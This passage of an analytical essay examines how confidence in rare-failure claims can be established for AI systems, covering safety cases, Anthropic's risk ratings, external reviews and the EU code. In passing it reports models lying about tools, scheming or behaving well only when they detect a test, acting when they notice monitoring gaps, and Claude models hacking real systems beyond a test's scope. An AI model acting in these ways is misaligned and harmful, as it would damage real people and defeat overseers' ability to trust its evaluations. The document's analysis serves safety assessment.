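After one failure, sometimes no number of failure-free demands is enough. If the middle interval ended above about 2.2 in 10,000 instead of at 1 in 10,000, the worst-case chance of completing 46 demands without failure would never reach 99%. If an assessor had stated only a 99% belief in perfection, the worst-case failure probability would become 100%, because the failure rules out perfection and the assessor has said nothing about how often an imperfect system fails. Assessors who expect occasional failures therefore have to state in advance what they believe about imperfect systems.

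### Changes to the software and its surroundings

Zhao and colleagues also considered what happens when a manufacturer updates a car that has already driven its 69 million clean miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the old miles count in full and the new version needs no more. At 99% certainty, the new version needs 19 million clean miles of its own. At 80%, it needs about 170 million. This is more than the old version needed, because the assessor's 90% belief in the safety target applied directly only to the old version.

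This objection is more serious for language models. Retraining can change a model's behaviour in ways nobody intended. Lying about tools became three times as common between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. A developer would struggle to justify 99% confidence that the next model is no worse in any important respect.

A change of surroundings causes the same difficulty. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) argues that a single failure probability with independent trials is rarely adequate for machine-learning components, because their performance depends so much on context. It divides a component's operating conditions into situations, estimates a failure rate for each, and weights each rate by how often its situation occurs. In its simplified example, rain, wind and time of day produce eight situations. Such a list would be much harder to draw up for everything the public might ask a chatbot.

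### Runs that aren't independent

Suppose the 10,000 clean runs in the second worked example consisted of 100 groups of 100 near-identical prompts, and all the runs in a group succeeded or failed together. The test would then contain only 100 independent results, and the worst case would be 3.7 in 100,000, a hundred times the figure for 10,000 independent runs. Real dependence is usually weaker, but Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work in which small departures from independence had a significant effect.

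People can also deliberately repeat a language model's failures. Someone who finds a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards can use it thousands of times and share it with others. A test on ordinary prompts gives little information about how often that will happen.

### Failures that the test can't detect

The worked examples assume that testers notice every failure, which is reasonable for fatal crashes but much less reasonable for wrong legal advice. If testers catch half of all failures regardless of type, the worst case after 10,000 clean runs only doubles, to 7.4 in 10 million. If they always miss one type, the clean runs provide no evidence about that type, and the worst case stays at 1 in 100 however long the test lasts. The same is true if a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, which isn't a concern with a reactor's protection system.

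### Faster testing, weaker starting beliefs

Language models do have the advantage that they can be tested quickly. Butler and Finelli noted that testing can establish very low failure rates for a system that rarely receives inputs in use but can process them quickly in a test. If the system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, their million years of testing would take 16 days. A chatbot isn't such a system, but its developer can run many copies at once. If each answer takes 10 seconds, 10,000 copies can produce the three million answers needed to bound the failure rate at 1 in a million in 50 minutes. For an agent whose tasks take a day each, the same test would take 300 days. Marking the results could take much longer in either case.

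The starting belief is harder to supply. Littlewood and Strigini considered an assessor who knows only that a development method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses. If the assessor starts from ignorance, the probability that the method succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 99% takes 98 successes with no failures, and no developer has such a record with language models. The new product must also be similar enough to the old ones for their record to apply.

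Bishop and colleagues suggest that an expert could more comfortably defend some probability that a system is perfect if it has a simple function, a simple design and a formal proof of correctness. Language models have none of these. They also usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a safe answer once can still produce a harmful one later, as Angell and colleagues showed by repeated sampling. For the model itself, an assessor can at best defend a belief that the failure rate is below some bound, and the worst-case estimate of the failure rate then never falls below that bound.

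A belief in perfection is easier to defend for a small conventional program that limits what the model can do, such as one that rejects any payment above $100, because engineers can specify exactly what the program should do and try to prove that it does it. The second worked example could then apply to the payment limit, but it would provide no evidence about the harm the model can do with smaller payments.

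## Rare-failure claims in safety cases for frontier AI

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have written them for decades. Some developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, also write them because nobody can specify a language model as exactly as a payment limit.

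A failure rate can appear in a safety case's claim, such as "the model causes serious harm in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs", or in its evidence, such as a test of 30,000 runs without harm. Confidence in the claim is separate from the failure rate. Even at 95% confidence, most of the expected harm can come from the 5% chance that the claim is false, as conservative Bayesian inference shows.

Safety cases sometimes lack an analysis of confidence in their claims. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes an example case for a company called RobotCorp, whose main claim includes a target of 1 in 10,000. One of the objections listed in the example is that nobody derived this number or assessed confidence in it. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Google DeepMind's case that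 its models were unable to scheme, or secretly work against their developers, also lacked an analysis of how much confidence its claims needed.

### Combining confidence in a cyber-misuse argument

Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to calculate the missing number for part of an argument about cyberattacks. They used Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0. The developer first builds an argument in which the main claim follows logically from smaller claims, each supported by evidence. The developer then looks for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, its evidence or the step between them, and decides whether the remaining doubts are acceptable. Bloomfield and Rushby allow numerical confidence only for an argument that has passed the logical checks.

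The main claim in the example, whose details are all hypothetical, is that deploying the model does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. Developers can test a model on known kinds of attack, but not on kinds that nobody has invented yet. For those, the argument relies on two further claims. The first is that the developer would detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days, and the second is that an attack would do less than $1 billion of damage in that time. The evidence for the second claim is that no new kind of attack has yet done more damage than that in the seven days after its detection.

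The seven-day claim depends on three smaller claims and an assumption that no time passes between the steps. Each of the three also needs a side-claim, for example that a shutdown drill was realistic. Barrett and colleagues assigned these illustrative confidences:

| Claim | Confidence given the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within 1 day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
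| Staff update the safety case within 5 days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| The developer takes the model offline within 1 day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| No time passes between the steps | | 0.8 | 0.8 |

One way to combine the seven confidences is to multiply them, which gives about 0.17. The other is to add up the doubts. A confidence of 0.6 leaves a doubt of 0.4, and the seven doubts add up to 1.5. Confidence in the seven-day claim must be at least 1 minus this total, which is −0.5. Confidence can't be negative, so this method gives a lower bound of 0.

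Adding the doubts gives a valid lower bound however the doubts are related, although Barrett and colleagues describe both methods as assuming independence. Multiplication needs independence, which is doubtful here because the same team and budget might support all three steps. If the doubts overlapped as much as possible, confidence in the whole argument would be 0.6, the smallest of the seven numbers. The judgements are therefore compatible with any confidence from 0 to 0.6.

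The conclusion can also be true when part of the argument is false. If detection takes two days and the update takes four, the developer still meets the seven-day limit, but the calculation counts this as a failure.

To reach 95% confidence in the seven-day claim, each of the seven numbers would have to be about 99.3%. A full safety case is much larger, and one with 100 such parts would need about 99.95% for each. Splitting a claim into smaller, better-supported steps can lower the calculated confidence even though it makes the argument more thorough. To compensate, Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors raise the result by hand, but two assessors may then get different answers from the same case.

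### Where the numbers come from

Some of the probabilities a safety case needs are forecasts, such as whether executives would shut down a profitable model. Barrett and colleagues tested the Delphi method as a way to get such forecasts. In this method, experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. The researchers used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini as the experts, each with a role such as economist or policy analyst. On 100 questions about events whose outcomes were already known, the panel was better calibrated than the forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site.

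The panel then estimated how likely each of eight defeaters was to hold up under investigation. It gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, and gave 19% to the eighth, that models might scheme and get around fine-tuning. The eighth was the only one about a model deliberately misbehaving, but a single low estimate can't show whether GPT-4o-mini tends to underestimate this risk or was right.

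The researchers repeated the whole process ten times and found standard deviations of only 4 to 7 percentage points. They count this consistency in the method's favour, but ChatGPT's trivia forecasts were also consistent even though they were too high.

Barrett and colleagues also put 95% ranges around the panel's forecasts of the known events by treating each forecast as worth ten observations. With a uniform prior, a forecast of 70% has a range of about 39% to 89%. With 100 observations, the range would be about 60% to 78%. The width depends on this choice, so it does not measure how much the panel knew.

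Barrett and colleagues agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that these calculations are useful for comparing arguments, but not as absolute measures of confidence. Suppose refuting the objection about slow detection would raise confidence in the claim it challenges from 0.6 to 0.85, and refuting the objection about executives would raise confidence in the claim it challenges from 0.8 to 0.9. Overall confidence would rise from 0.17 to 0.25 in the first case and to 0.20 in the second. Because the confidences are multiplied, the first change always improves the total by 42% and the second by 12.5%, whatever the other inputs are. The developer can therefore decide which objection to investigate first even if most of the other numbers are wrong.

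### Anthropic's verbal ratings

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rates the risk of catastrophe in words. The first of its reports, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), considered whether a model might, on its own, take harmful actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. The ratings for this kind of risk have since risen, although the exact definition of the risk has varied.

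| Report | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | "very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | "very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and others | "low" |

These ratings describe the chance that a catastrophe happens at all, not the share of runs that go wrong. Suppose "very low" meant a 1% chance over 100 million independent runs. The failure rate per run would be about 1 in 10 billion. By the rule of three, a test would need about 30 billion runs without a failure to support that rate, so Anthropic has to argue indirectly.

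Anthropic's April 2026 *Alignment Risk Update* separates whether Mythos Preview would attempt something harmful from whether the attempt would succeed despite monitoring and security. If the chance of an attempt is 1 in 1,000 and the chance that it succeeds is 1 in 100, the chance of harm is 1 in 100,000. But the 1 in 100 has to be the success rate for the attempts the model would actually make. A model that acts only when it has noticed a gap in the monitoring could succeed far more often than one that acts at random.

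Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) gives four lines of evidence against severe hidden misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in general. Anthropic judges such misalignment "unlikely" based on experience with earlier models and "unlikely" based on tests of the finished models. It judges it "somewhat unlikely" based on experience with deliberately harmful training, and gives the same rating based on a review of the actual training. Its overall judgement is "very unlikely".

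Unlike in the seven-day claim, adding a line of evidence to this argument can raise confidence, because each line supports the same conclusion. How much confidence rises depends on whether the lines share a weakness. Suppose a reader starts at even odds, and each line alone would reduce the chance of misalignment to 20%. If the four are independent, together they reduce it to about 0.4%. If a model could defeat all four by behaving well whenever it suspects a test, together they may reduce it no further than one line would, to 20%. Anthropic lists as one of the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

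### Observed rates behind the ratings

Anthropic's measured rates provide only limited support for these ratings. According to the April report, a check for flaws in training tasks found and fixed many problems but missed some, and Anthropic had not quantified how well the check worked.

In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reported four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. It missed some transcripts from tests with internet access, which contained the fourth case. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

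Three cases in 141,000 transcripts is 1 in 47,000, and four in 481 million is about 1 in 120 million. The second rate is over 2,500 times lower, mainly because the wider search included very many transcripts in which such a break-in was much less likely or impossible. Neither rate describes ordinary use, because the models ran without their usual cyber safeguards on tasks that asked them to hack.

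A test by the UK AI Security Institute found a much higher rate. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. That is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 36% if the runs were independent. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the cyber safeguards were again off. A rate this high can be compatible with a low risk of catastrophe if nearly all the actions do limited harm, but the argument then depends on how severe the failures are, which their frequency doesn't show.

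The change to "low" in August shows a problem with verbal ratings. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low", and raised the rating because of uncertainty rather than new evidence. One word had to express both the estimated risk and Anthropic's doubt about that estimate, so a reader who sees only "low" can't tell which changed. A statement such as "probably below 1 in 1,000, but with a 10% chance of being above 1 in 100" (the numbers are invented) would separate the estimate from the doubt.

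### How outside reviewers judged the reports

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these reports. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it agreed with the pilot report's conclusion. For Opus 4.6, METR (2026) again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, although it considered several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

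That record has the limits of any failure-free test, and it provides little evidence about sabotage that nobody would notice for months.

The February report also covered the risk from models that automate research and development, which Anthropic rated very low. METR did not think the report adequately supported that rating. METR agreed that catastrophic risk of this kind was low for the models in the August report, but said in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that it was plausible the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A reviewer can thus accept a rating but reject part of the argument for it, and a single confidence figure for the whole report would hide that disagreement.

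The reviewers also had access to different information. For the August section on automated research, METR had a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions.

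### What the EU code asks developers to state

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. Developers who follow it must identify these risks and assess the probability and severity of each, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

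The EU's Code of Practice accepts a probability distribution or numerical ranges, but also verbal scores and combinations such as an "unlikely" event with a "high" impact. This is less demanding than the requirement to quantify both probability and severity that AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes. Anthropic's verbal ratings would therefore be an acceptable format, as long as they covered severity as well as probability.

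The code deals with uncertainty mainly through a safety margin. When developers decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must allow for possible errors in their assessments, later improvements in the model's capabilities and possible safeguard failures. The code mentions the accuracy of similar past assessments as one consideration. Developers must also explain their uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model. But the code doesn't require a confidence level or a range around each estimate.

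A developer could calculate such a margin from the errors in its past forecasts. OpenAI's past errors give a 95% range for the actual rate that extends up to 3.6 times the forecast. If a developer with the same record would accept at most 10 cases per 100,000 replies, it would need a forecast below about 2.8 per 100,000. No developer can calculate a margin for catastrophes this way, because none has a record of catastrophe forecasts and outcomes.

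### The dispute over numerical confidence

Supporters of numerical confidence estimates want decision-makers to see how much doubt remains and to compare one safety case with another. The review of DeepMind's case recommends that reviewers ask the developer how confident it is in the main claim, or at least in the parts it considers weakest. Ideally, the reviewers make their own judgement first, so that the developer's answer doesn't influence them.

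Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and one positively. Some doubted that anyone could reliably reduce qualitative evidence to a single figure. *Defeater Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard record for each objection to a safety case, warns that people can manipulate confidence figures to create an illusion of rigour.

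A verbal rating depends on the same judgements, though, and developers can adjust it just as easily. Barrett and colleagues point out that developers who write safety cases for their own models are prone to motivated reasoning. With a number, a reviewer can at least ask why a confidence is 0.8 rather than 0.6 and calculate how much the difference matters.

The objection that high confidence is out of reach is harder to answer. One could reply that decision-makers should know if an honest calculation gives only 17%, but that figure is partly a result of the method, which penalises thorough arguments and ignores that a conclusion can be true even when a step towards it is false. If a regulator required 95% by this method, developers would have a reason to write shorter arguments that disclose fewer doubts.

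*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises work on frontier safety cases for departing from established practice in safety engineering. Returning to that practice would not settle the dispute over confidence figures, because some of its own practitioners distrust them. It would probably mean putting more effort into defining the system and its use, checking the logic and resolving objections before calculating a confidence. That order makes sense because a precise confidence is not useful if the argument is invalid.

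Stated probabilities are most useful for smaller claims that someone can check. If a developer is 80% confident that it could take a model offline within a day, unannounced drills can test that claim. When Anthropic reported its first three security incidents in July, it could have stated a probability that a wider search would find another, and readers could have scored that forecast against the September result. A developer with a good record on many such forecasts would deserve more trust when it judges claims that nobody can test, though the record would come from fairly common events and might not show how well the developer judges the risk of catastrophes.

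### A model's own estimate as evidence

A safety case could include a model's estimate of its own failure rate as evidence, with a side-claim that such estimates are accurate enough to rely on. This side-claim currently lacks support for misbehaviour, because models have predicted their own behaviour no better than that of other models.

Barrett and colleagues describe methods for weighing evidence that an assessor can use to decide whether a model's estimate of its own failure rate would help. The assessor asks how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how probable if it were false. A model that always reports a rate of zero would do so in both cases, so its report should not change anyone's confidence in the claim.

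Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model's failure rate exceeds the required limit. Past experience suggests that models above the limit warn of this 10% of the time, and models below it give a false warning 1% of the time. If the model gives no warning, the assessor's estimate falls only to about 9.2%. If it does give one, the estimate rises to about 53%. A warning could therefore be a useful reason to stop a release, even when the lack of one gives almost no reason to approve it.

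Nobody yet knows those two percentages for rare failures. To measure them, developers would need many settings in which they already knew whether the failure rate was above or below the limit. Showing that one setting is below a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure, so 100 such settings would take three million. Developers would also have to show that the percentages still held for a newer model, and for a model with information that its answer could delay its release.

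The model's estimate would also have to provide evidence that the tests don't. Barrett and colleagues give a formula under which a second piece of evidence supports a claim most when it is unlikely given the first piece alone, but likely if the claim is also true. A model that has read its test results and repeats them adds no evidence. An estimate for inputs that the tests didn't cover could add more, but developers would find it harder to check.

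The Next Web reports that Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft of the August risk report misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes, and the model began by acknowledging a conflict of interest, since a Claude model was reviewing an assessment of Claude models. People can check any omission that such a review identifies by reading the documents, but if it identifies none, they have to rely on the model having searched thoroughly and answered honestly.
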